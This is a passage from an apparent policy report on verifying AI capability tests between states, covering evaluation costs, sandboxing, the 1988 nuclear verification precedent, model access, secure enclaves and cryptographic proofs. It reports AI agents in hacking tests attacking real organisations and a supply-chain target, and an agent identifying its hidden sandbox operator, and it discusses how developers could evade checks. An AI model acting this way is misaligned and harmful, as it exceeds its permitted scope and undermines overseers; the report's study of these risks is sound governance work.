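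Most states have no comparable institute. Of the UN's 193 members, nine have national institutes in the network, and the EU AI Office acts for 26 more. That leaves 158, including India and China. Even if a few of the others have small teams, about 150 states probably have no institute that could check a disputed score.

### What a serious test costs

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. The 2025 hacking tests had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model in one configuration could therefore use nearly 3 billion tokens, which would cost about $15,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Running all ten configurations that the institutes tried would take up to 33 billion tokens and cost about $160,000. The actual cost would be lower because many attempts end before the limit.

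But those limits are now out of date. Kimi K3 was allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network. With that limit, the same 119 tasks could use 119 billion tokens in a single configuration and cost about $600,000. Doubling the limit hardly improved scores in 2025, but the models then were weaker and tended to repeat themselves or give up. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning that cheap tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

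Good test tasks can cost more than the computing. UK AISI needed thousands of hours to build its first sets of tests; for scale, 5,000 hours is about a year's work for three people. If every task needed an unpublished software flaw at the $50,000 to $100,000 quoted earlier, a test with 41 tasks would cost about $2 million to $4 million, and its owner could reuse it only until the tasks leaked.

A first serious hacking evaluation could therefore cost several million dollars, and each later one several hundred thousand. These rough figures exclude the permanent staff and the secure facility. A rich state could easily afford this for one kind of danger. A small state may have more trouble finding people who can do the work than finding the money.

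### When a model under test attacks outsiders

A hacking test gives a model tools and a reason to break into systems. The tester has to make sure that the model attacks only the targets provided, and in 2026 some of the most experienced testers failed to do so. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI. UK AISI then found that AI agents in one of its own hacking evaluations, which it called routine, had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

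Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. UK AISI announced security changes on 1 October and acknowledged that more work remained. It also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

UK AISI had been working on this problem before the incident. In April, it placed an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. A state with a much smaller team probably won't build a better sandbox on its first attempt.

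Cutting the test machine off from the internet as a precaution can make the score misleading, because the model may fail only for lack of an ordinary tool it can't download. In an automated review of one set of 2025 hacking tasks, Seah and colleagues found signs of failed internet access in almost all of about 40 hard tasks. Testers can copy the necessary files and services into the sandbox, but this takes time and they have to guess what the model will need. Baek and colleagues ran local copies of most services but used a real workspace for the messaging program Slack, which was hard to copy.

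A treaty would make the consequences of a mistake worse. If the challenging state's institute tested the home state's model and the model broke into a hospital's computers in a third country, the challenging state could blame the home state for the model's behaviour, and the home state could blame the challenging state for the faulty sandbox. The treaty would need to settle in advance who pays for the damage and set a minimum security standard for institutes that run dangerous tests. That standard would exclude some states that want to do their own testing.

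### Choices for a state that cannot test

Relying on an ally is the cheapest choice. In 2026 UK AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI security. A state that relies on an ally gets skilled testers without building a team, but it cannot independently assess any model in which the ally has an interest. It also depends on whomever the ally depends on. UK AISI, for example, relies on American companies and the US government for access to American models.

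A state could instead hire a private evaluator and choose which questions to ask. The evaluator would lack some of the national security information that, as UK AISI points out, state-backed testers can draw on. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accrediting private evaluators and helping them build relationships with AI companies. Accreditation would help a government without experts avoid hiring a bad tester, but the tester would still need the developer's permission to test a closed model.

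Neighbouring states could pool their resources. Twenty governments paying £3.3 million each would match UK AISI's budget, and a shared institute could hire from all twenty countries and test in their languages. Each government would give up control over priorities and would sometimes have to accept a finding it disliked. The EU AI Office shows that this can work, but it depends on courts and a common market that took decades to build. A new regional body would have no comparable power to make an American or Chinese company hand over a model.

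A small state that deferred to an international body would get the same result as every other state, and perhaps a vote on the rules. But it would give up the right to reach its own conclusion about a model that might endanger it. It would also have to wait, because no such body exists yet, although some proposals would turn the network into one.

Whichever of these it chooses, a state can keep a small team to check other institutes' tests. In the 2025 hacking exercise, Kenya, Canada and South Korea examined other institutes' results. A few specialists with the full logs could look for broken tasks, regrade a sample and ask why a tester stopped when it did. Checking costs far less than running the test and needs no sandbox, but the team could not find an ability that the model didn't show in the original test. It would also need a treaty right to see the logs, which may contain the secret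 tasks.

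## Rivals measure each other: the 1988 nuclear test experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had accused each other of breaking a limit on nuclear tests, agreed to let the Americans measure an explosion at the Soviet test site and the Soviets measure one at the American site. This is the closest precedent for reciprocal testing of AI models. It also shows that a dispute over measurement can be largely about something else.

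### A limit and a disputed correction

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 bans underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the limit to a negotiation inside the US government. The head of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limit from 1976, but the US Senate didn't consent to ratification until 1990.

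To estimate a foreign test's yield, analysts measured its seismic waves from abroad and applied a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so an explosion of the same size appeared larger. The Americans had known about this problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and got an estimate of 300 kilotons from the Nevada formula.

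In 1977 a US Air Force review panel agreed that seismic readings of Soviet tests needed a correction for geology. To avoid underestimating any test, it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. If the geology doubled the apparent yield, a legal 150-kiloton test would look like 300 kilotons. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the correction would divide that figure by √2 instead of 2, and the test would still appear to be about 212 kilotons.

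From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that all the readings from Soviet tests were within the range expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less.

Officials also misused the random error. They put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a state that cheats can't choose which way the error goes. With that uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test has about a one in five chance of reading 150 or less, and the chance that three such tests all would is less than 1%. A state testing at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to break the treaty half the time.

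van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban and believed that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. Others had real doubts about the method. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, argued that distant seismic readings weren't accurate enough to verify the treaty. The two countries could have improved them by exchanging the true yields of past tests, as the treaty required once both had ratified it. But some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the readings.

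### Preparing two explosions

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant readings with CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet Union preferred seismology. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that a December 1987 agreement authorised both methods, on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons.

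The first Soviet delegation arrived in Nevada in January 1988. Troy Wade, the senior American official who met it, recalls in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007) that its leader told the press, in effect, that the Soviets didn't trust the United States and didn't believe the measurements were possible. CORRTEX needed a perfectly straight hole, and the Soviets said they couldn't drill one. The Americans offered to drill it themselves. Wade expected the offer to end the project, but Moscow agreed. The Americans flew in a drill rig and crew on military transport planes with Soviet navigators on board, which Wade remembers costing about $12 million.

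The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the rules, which ran to 105 pages. Forty-five Soviet staff worked in Nevada, behind a plastic fence that Americans could cross only by invitation. In June the two sides exchanged data on five past explosions each, along with rock cores from their test areas. Each side could search the other's belongings, and in July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. Washington called it a misunderstanding, but the three didn't return to the site.

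### What the instruments showed

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the Soviet one, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons. The American ambassador to the talks said the yield was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it.

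The ambassador was probably right. The US government gave CORRTEX an uncertainty factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 was consistent with a true yield as low as 125. But Washington had been reluctant to make the same kind of allowance for error for Soviet tests.

The United States did not publish the yield of the Soviet explosion. van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had permitted its release, but a former American ambassador declared in court that the two sides had never agreed on this. Other evidence suggests that seismology was more accurate than its critics claimed. A Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had also recorded four of them, and the seismic readings were accurate to within the same factor of 1.3.

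The United States never fully withdrew its accusations. In a February 1990 report, the government no longer called the violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. But the experiment did produce a procedure that both governments could accept. They wrote it into a new protocol, the Senate consented in September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

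The procedure was little used. The right to measure applied only to tests at least 200 days after entry into force, and the last Soviet test took place in October 1990, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules.

### The equipment rules of 1990

The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) let the visiting side take measurements near the explosion for any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, or record it at three seismic stations in the host country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, the visitors could inspect the site and take rock samples. These thresholds were well below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, so a host could not avoid inspection by declaring a planned yield just under the limit.

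The main difficulty was that instruments close to a bomb can reveal its design as well as its yield. The visitors therefore delivered two identical sets of the main measuring equipment. The host chose one for the test, and both sides sealed it until the visitors were ready to install it. The host could then examine the other set in private for up to 30 days. The visitors couldn't know which set the host would examine, so hiding an extra sensor was risky, and the host couldn't tamper with the set in use without breaking a seal.

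The host also supplied a device, of a type both sides had approved, that blocked any signal unrelated to the yield. After the explosion, the visitors made two copies of the data and the host picked one. The visitors kept only the other copy.

Under the protocol, each side interpreted its own copy of the data, and disagreements went to a commission of the two governments. The protocol appointed no neutral judge of the yield. In the terms used for AI models, the rivals shared the role of tester, and each acted as its own decider.

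### What carries over to AI models

The dispute over Soviet yields resembles the earlier example in which two institutes scored one model at 44 and 57. Each institute's prompts, tools and time limits affect the score, much as the rock affected seismic readings. If both institutes first tested a model whose weights anyone can download, with staff from each side present, they could learn how far their methods differ before arguing about a secret model.

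Some of the equipment rules also have rough equivalents:

| Nuclear rule | Possible rule for AI tests |
| --- | --- |
| Exchange yields and rock cores from past tests | Exchange results and logs from tests of older models |
| Host examines one of two identical sets of equipment | Host examines a random half of the test tasks, and the testers use the other half |
| A device cuts off signals unrelated to the yield | Only agreed results leave the test computer |
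| Each side keeps a copy of the data | Each side keeps a copy of the agreed results |
| Inspection rights start well below the limit | The right to test a model starts well below the treaty threshold |

Testers would lose more by splitting the tasks than by splitting the equipment, because a cable is still useful after a rival has examined it, but a hacking task built on an unpublished software flaw is not. If testers needed 100 tasks for the final score, they would have to write 200 and give half to the host. The host could also use the half it saw to guess what the other half was like, and train its next model accordingly.

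Calibration would also be less reliable for AI models, because they respond differently to the same set-up. The rock under a nuclear test site stays the same from one explosion to the next, so a correction that works for one test should work for others nearby. Singapore's and South Korea's agent tests disagreed widely in only one of six comparisons, so calibrating on one model might not show how far the testers' results would differ on another.

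### An explosion cannot be copied

The 1974 treaty restricted explosions, not the bombs themselves. The visitors didn't need to know whether the host had a bigger bomb in storage, because storing one was legal and seismographs around the world would detect a large test. An AI treaty would restrict the models themselves, and a model running in a closed data centre produces no signal that other countries could detect. The host could therefore submit a weaker version for testing and keep the stronger one, or train the model further after the test.

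An explosion also destroys the bomb, so the visitors can't take it with them, whereas a tester who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Even the records of a test could be valuable, because they would show a rival how the model reasons, and a developer could train its own model on them. Under the arrangement in the table, each side therefore receives only agreed results. But an institute needs full logs to find cheating or a broken task, so withholding them to protect the model makes the score harder to check.

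Measuring a model also differs from measuring an explosion, which has one physical yield, even if measuring it requires judgment. Van der Vink and Paine describe an American test of 62 kilotons for which CORRTEX gave an average of 110 when analysts used 4.5 milliseconds of data and 60 when they used a narrower window. The known yield showed that the narrower window was better. A model has no comparable true score, since better prompts or more computing time might always bring out more ability.

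Averaging therefore helps less with AI tests than with seismic measurements. Three independent seismic methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, have a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5, because readings that are too high partly cancel readings that are too low. If three teams all fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, each will score it too low, and so the average will be too low.

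### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the obvious candidates for reciprocal AI testing, but their official talks are at a much earlier stage. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement. Senior officials met in New York in September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they agreed to continue talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi made a three-day visit to the White House the same month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*).

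Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government appears to have publicly offered to let the other test a model.

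The proposed alert system could still be a useful start. Under the nuclear protocol, the United States and the Soviet Union sent notices through risk reduction centres that they had agreed to set up in 1987, before either had measured the other's explosions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests another modest step, in which today's two rivals would share some of their approaches to testing for dangerous abilities without exposing any models.

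In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examined how to turn an agreement's goals into concrete claims that each side could check. "This model completes fewer than 50 of these 100 tasks" is such a claim, as was "this explosion was below 150 kilotons", while "this model is safe" is too vague to check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat the three as complementary. Reciprocal testing fits best under oversight. They acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper shows that Chinese and American researchers can agree on a list of options, but it doesn't commit either government to any of them.

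### Obstacles to testing each other's models

In 1988 each side opened one test site and received roughly the same access in return. A similar exchange between American and Chinese developers would be unequal, because CAISI can already test China's leading open models without permission, while the strongest American models are closed. The main benefit would be access to unreleased Chinese models for the United States and access to nearly every leading American model for China. Washington would probably consider that a bad trade unless the treaty also placed restrictions on Chinese developers that Washington valued.

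A gap in capability adds to the problem. If only American models are above the threshold, Chinese testers can burden American companies without risking retaliation. If both countries have models near the threshold, each has a reason to test fairly, because the other could respond to an inflated score by inflating scores too. The balance can shift quickly, as it did when Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro.

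The nuclear procedure would also be too slow for that pace, because it required at least 200 days' notice of a test, about twice the time between those two models. An AI treaty would need permanent teams and equipment that the host had already approved.

The fear of espionage is harder to remove. Wade recalls that both delegations in 1988 included intelligence agents, and the governments went ahead because they could limit what the agents saw. American officials now accuse Chinese developers of copying American models, which Lim and Kok list among the obstacles to cooperation. Giving a Chinese team broad access to a closed American model would add to that concern. China would have similar reasons to worry about an American team, especially one that included the NSA.

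Rival companies have found reciprocal testing difficult even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Those models were already on sale, so the companies would have risked much less than two governments would by giving each other access to secret ones.

### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact doesn't require trust or shared values. Neither country would benefit from AI systems that escape control or help someone make a biological weapon. They could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI, and on which work to slow or stop when those signs appear. Perfect verification is impossible, but Wagman thinks it is enough to make cheating so easy to detect and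 so damaging to the cheater that complying is the better choice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also put verification at the centre of their proposed US-Chinese agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

The 1988 experiment supports part of this argument, since the Soviet delegation arrived saying that it didn't trust its hosts. Confidence grew as the teams worked together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, as saying that both sides "developed a level of trust in each other" step by step. But the same account attributes the experiment to the thaw in relations after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The governments could run the experiment without trusting each other's word, but only because they wanted an agreement.

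Sceptics can also object that verification requires a lot of access. Asia Society warns that US-Chinese talks are vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification, security and relative advantage. Big nuclear explosions largely met Wagman's condition, that cheating be easy enough to detect, before anyone visited a test site. For AI models, meeting it would depend on access that each government has to grant, and a government that fears espionage may refuse even if it intends to comply.

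van der Vink and Paine raise a different objection, that governments can use verification to avoid an agreement. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that opponents of a full test ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The method needs a hole next to a known explosion, so it can't detect secret tests, and time spent on it was time not spent verifying a complete ban. A government that opposed limits on AI could similarly insist on perfect access to its rival's models and blame the rival when talks failed.

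A joint test of an open model would be a low-risk way to find out whether either government is serious. American and Chinese institutes could both test Kimi K3.1 Pro on tasks that neither side minds disclosing, and publish their scores together. Neither would have to reveal a secret model. If they couldn't agree even to that, exchanging closed models would be hopeless for now. Otherwise, they would next need a way to test a closed model without handing over its weights.

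## Testing a model without handing over its weights

To find everything a closed model can do, an outside tester may need to study its internal calculations as well as its answers. Access is the hardest practical question in testing because the developer wants to keep the weights from being stolen, while the tester wants to keep its tasks secret. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights in order to keep its tests secret.

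### Four levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, according to how much of a model's inner workings the tester can see. It counts further training as white-box access, but the table lists further training separately because a developer can offer it through an interface and keep the weights.

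| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude | What the owner risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions through an interface | Send prompts and read the answers | A success shows an ability; a failure may come from safeguards or weak prompts | A rival trains its own model on the answers |
| Intermediate outputs | Also read word probabilities and some internal calculations | Scores are more precise, and signs of manipulation are easier to find | The outputs reveal the model's size and design |
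| Further training | Also train the model on similar tasks | How much more ability a modest effort brings out | The tester learns how to defeat the safeguards |
| Full weights | Use any method on its own computers | The most thorough result, which others can repeat on the same copy | Someone steals the model |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers often get only the first level of access, and developers decide whether to grant more. Testers can learn a lot from questions alone if the developer gives them a version without safeguards and enough time. But Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

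Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the networks' size, their access to the audited model and the number of queries they could make. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different question. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. For detecting lies by four language models, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer the auditor could see.

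None of these tasks measured a dangerous ability, and the first two used small models built for the experiment, so the results are only indirect evidence about hacking tests. Still, the results suggest a compromise for a treaty, in which testers could use a large computing budget to measure a model's score through an interface, and get deeper access only to check that the developer hasn't manipulated the answers.

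### A data centre that both sides verify

The most detailed plan for rivals who won't exchange weights comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both states would help to build, inspect and guard. A model could be run there on a set of secret tests without either side seeing the other's secrets.

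The centre would preferably be in a third country not closely aligned with either state. Inspectors from both sides would check that the building and its equipment match an agreed design, and would check again at random times and whenever anything is repaired or upgraded. Cameras and other sensors would monitor the site for tampering. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both states, and each might be able to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site. Having several centres in different countries would stop any one host from using the threat of a shutdown as leverage.

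A leading AI chip is so complex that nobody can verify its entire structure without destroying it. The two states would therefore have to trust the manufacturer, supervise production together, or use older and simpler chips where speed matters less.

Before a test, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short string computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. It then sends the encrypted weights to the centre and the decryption key separately. The key can be locked so that only one machine can use it. After decrypting the weights, the machine recomputes their fingerprint and compares it with the published one. The challenging state delivers its secret tests in the same way.

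Both sides review the program that will run the test, though each can hide sensitive parts of its own code and data. Each machine then issues a signed statement of what software it has loaded, and both sides check this against the program they approved. Only the agreed result leaves the centre, and it could be as little as a yes or no on whether the model reached the threshold. Afterwards the machines delete the weights and the tests.

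Secret tests could expose weaknesses in the home state's defences. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The home state could refuse a test it distrusts, but refusing might look like admitting that the model is covered. Instead, assessors from neutral countries could inspect the tests.

If results are unclear, assessors could also read the full logs on site, where neither state would see them, and report a single yes or no. Microsoft and Huawei set some precedent for this by letting governments inspect their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But assessors would remember what they read. The strictest remedy Harack and colleagues consider is making assessors live and work in isolation for years, which the researchers regard as unworkable in most cases.

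The plan also makes it harder to test a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could leak out through those tools. Testers would have to copy the tools into the centre, as they do for other sealed-off tests. But a building with no outside connection would make an accident like the Hugging Face break-in much less likely.

No such centre appears to exist yet. Harack and colleagues thought construction could start at once, but they knew of no public solution to some of the security problems. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of a similar centre as medium and estimated that it would take one to six years. They also described a cruder version that might be ready sooner, with strict limits on how much data can leave and staff who have little contact with the outside world. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues list small,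 jointly secured computing clusters among the infrastructure that states still have to build. They expect that determined states will be able to get around hardware-based checks until research advances substantially.

### Testing on the developer's premises

Sending the testers to the model is much simpler, and companies already do it. The closest examples are the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. The weights stay where they are and the model runs at full speed. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use routinely, such as escorts, staff screening, document review rooms and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

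Testing a model on the developer's computers shows what that version did under the conditions the developer allowed, which can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, but they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

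Better terms would fix some of this, but testers would still have to trust the developer, which controls the computers and can see any test that runs on them. A foreign team would also have to trust the government that controls the building.

### Processors that hide data from their owner

Some recent chips have a protected mode, often called a secure enclave, that encrypts memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. If the software's source code is public, each side can rebuild the program and confirm that the fingerprint matches.

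Trask and colleagues used this method in 2026 to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. Singapore's institute tested the same model on its own private questions about harmful content. The developer and the tester each sent their material over an encrypted connection into an Nvidia H100 chip. Either side could hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts could use only approved functions, none of which could send data out. The tester received the overall scores, and the operators then shut down the protected area. A 2024 trial between UK AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a small and long outdated model, and five sample questions.

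The speed penalty of confidential computing is now small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1 to 3% when running models on Nvidia's newer B200 chips and 10 to 13% when training them. Poor configuration raised the loss to between 30 and 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), from ETH Zurich, reports a comparable loss of 4 to 8% on the older H100.

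Asad and Grunseid didn't test whether the protection holds, and there are reasons for doubt. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack to keep overhead low. Harack and colleagues add that Nvidia doesn't intend the protection on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that hosts the machines has physical access to them and skilled engineers. The protected mode is therefore much safer in a jointly guarded centre than in the home state's data centre.

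The method also relies on the chip manufacturer and the operator of the computers not colluding against a user. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model and ran the cloud service, so the testers still had to trust that Google wasn't colluding with the chip makers. Under a treaty, the home state might have legal power over both the manufacturer and the operator. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, which would give China a reason to doubt a test of an American model on their chips.

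### Mathematical proof that a model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The tester has to trust only the mathematics and its own computer, not the developer's chips, staff or building. But the developer sees the questions because it runs the model, so the method doesn't keep the test questions secret.

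In 2025 Harack and colleagues called such proofs impractical at scale. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one proof about a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) introduces a system 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because of faster hardware, but it doesn't yet hide the weights. A third system, FlashProve, does hide them and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token on an H100.

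At that rate, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need 0.056 seconds of proving time per token. Proving one attempt at the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 faced would take about 65 days on one chip if the attempt used all 100 million tokens allowed, or a day on 65 chips if the work divided evenly. At zkLLM's rate, it would take more than nine years on one chip. The actual times would probably be longer, because the FlashProve figure comes from texts of about 1,000 tokens and hacking attempts are much longer. Proofs are becoming practical for short questions and answers, but they still take a long time for the agent tests that matter most to a treaty.

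Checking only a sample of the model's calculations takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a version of this method in which the developer records a fingerprint of the whole calculation in about 6 milliseconds. But each check reveals some of the weights, so a rival could collect more of the model by running more checks.

| | Developer's premises | Protected processors | Zero-knowledge proofs |
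| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it shows | What the supplied version did | The agreed program ran on the submitted model and tests | A model with a known fingerprint gave this answer |
| Speed penalty | None | About 1 to 8% when running a model | About 65 chip-days for 100 million tokens in the example |
| Maturity in 2026 | In regular use | On sale; a few small tests between organisations | Research systems |
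| What the tester must trust | The developer | The chip maker and whoever controls the building | The mathematics |
| Whether tests stay secret | No | Yes, if the protection holds | No |

### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even a perfect test is useless if it is run on the wrong model. Harack and colleagues suggest a registry that would record each model's fingerprint, developer, tests and results. Inspectors could then check whether the model serving customers has the same fingerprint as the one that was tested.

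Protected processors could make this comparison automatically, but the main commercial services don't offer it. *Beyond Training* reports that Google sells protected computing but doesn't use it for its Gemini interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document nothing similar. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for commercial services, in which the developer fixes the model's fingerprint at publication and later proofs tie individual answers to it.

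Random checks could cover a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that fingerprint all data entering and leaving the centre, while the operator stores the data. Inspectors later pick records at random, and the operator has to reproduce them in a secure facility using the declared model. Optical splitters let each side observe the devices, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Nobody has yet built the full device, but the researchers expect that a small team could demonstrate it in a few months.

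If the operator misreports a fraction p of its records, k random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of finding at least one misreported record. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that used an undeclared model for one request in a thousand, however many requests there were in total. But if it used that model for only one request in a million, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. A developer that saved its strongest model for a few important tasks could easily escape detection.

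Repeating the same calculation on AI chips can also give slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and an operator could hide information in them. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would remove most of the room for hiding information this way.

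These checks apply only to computers the inspectors know about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that even chips with built-in verification can't show what happens in data centres that lack them. The checks also don't show whether a score reflects a model's full ability, since a developer may present a model in a way that makes it underperform.

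### When the developer updates the model

A fingerprint changes after any further training or compression, even if the model's abilities stay the same. Inspectors can use it to detect that a file is different, but not to judge whether the difference matters. Requiring a full test for every new fingerprint would give developers a reason to put off harmless improvements and security fixes, while never requiring one would let a developer pass the test and then train the model further.

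A treaty could require developers to register every new fingerprint and run a short set of tests. A full test would follow if scores on the short tests rose noticeably or if the update used more than a set amount of computation. The EU already uses a computation rule to decide when modifying another company's model creates new duties. The short tests are also necessary because Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same base as K3 but performed far better at hacking.

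Proofs of training might one day confirm how a developer updated a model, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers only models with up to 13 billion parameters. Just recording the weights in the form its proofs require took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, recording each new version of a model the size of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take four to five days, though more hardware might shorten this.

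A model can also become more capable without its fingerprint changing if someone gives it better tools or lets it reason for longer. Developers could include their own software and settings in the fingerprint, but customers would still build tools that nobody had tested. The challenging state would need the right to request another test when new methods appear, even if the weights haven't changed.

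### Which holder each technique helps most

Zero-knowledge proofs would help self-certification the most, because other states could check a developer's reported answers without trusting its computers. Someone other than the developer would still have to choose the tests and set the minimum effort that must go into eliciting the model's capabilities.

Testing on the premises suits the home state's national testing institute, which can use domestic law to enforce its visits and poses little risk of foreign theft. Protected processors would help a national institute that tests an ally's model, since the institute could keep its tasks secret without the ally giving up the weights. Allies are also more likely to trust the same chip makers.

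Rivals would gain the most from the jointly verified data centre because they have the least reason to trust each other's buildings, chips or staff. They would also find it the hardest to set up, since they would have to agree on the site, the equipment and every program that runs there. An international testing body could operate the centre for them, but the registry with random checks would help such a body most. The body could hold the fingerprints of all covered models and apply the same checks in every country, whereas a state running the registry would learn a lot about its rivals' models.

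## Three proposals for an international testing authority

States that wanted an international testing body would have to create one. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Of three designs published between 2023 and 2025, one would create an agency with its own testers, another would rely on national institutes, and the third would have an international body check each state's regulation instead of its models.

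All three proposals use training computation to decide which models to cover, so a score of 44 or 57 in the earlier example wouldn't by itself determine whether a model is covered. Tests mainly affect what happens afterwards, such as whether development may continue.

### An agency with its own testers

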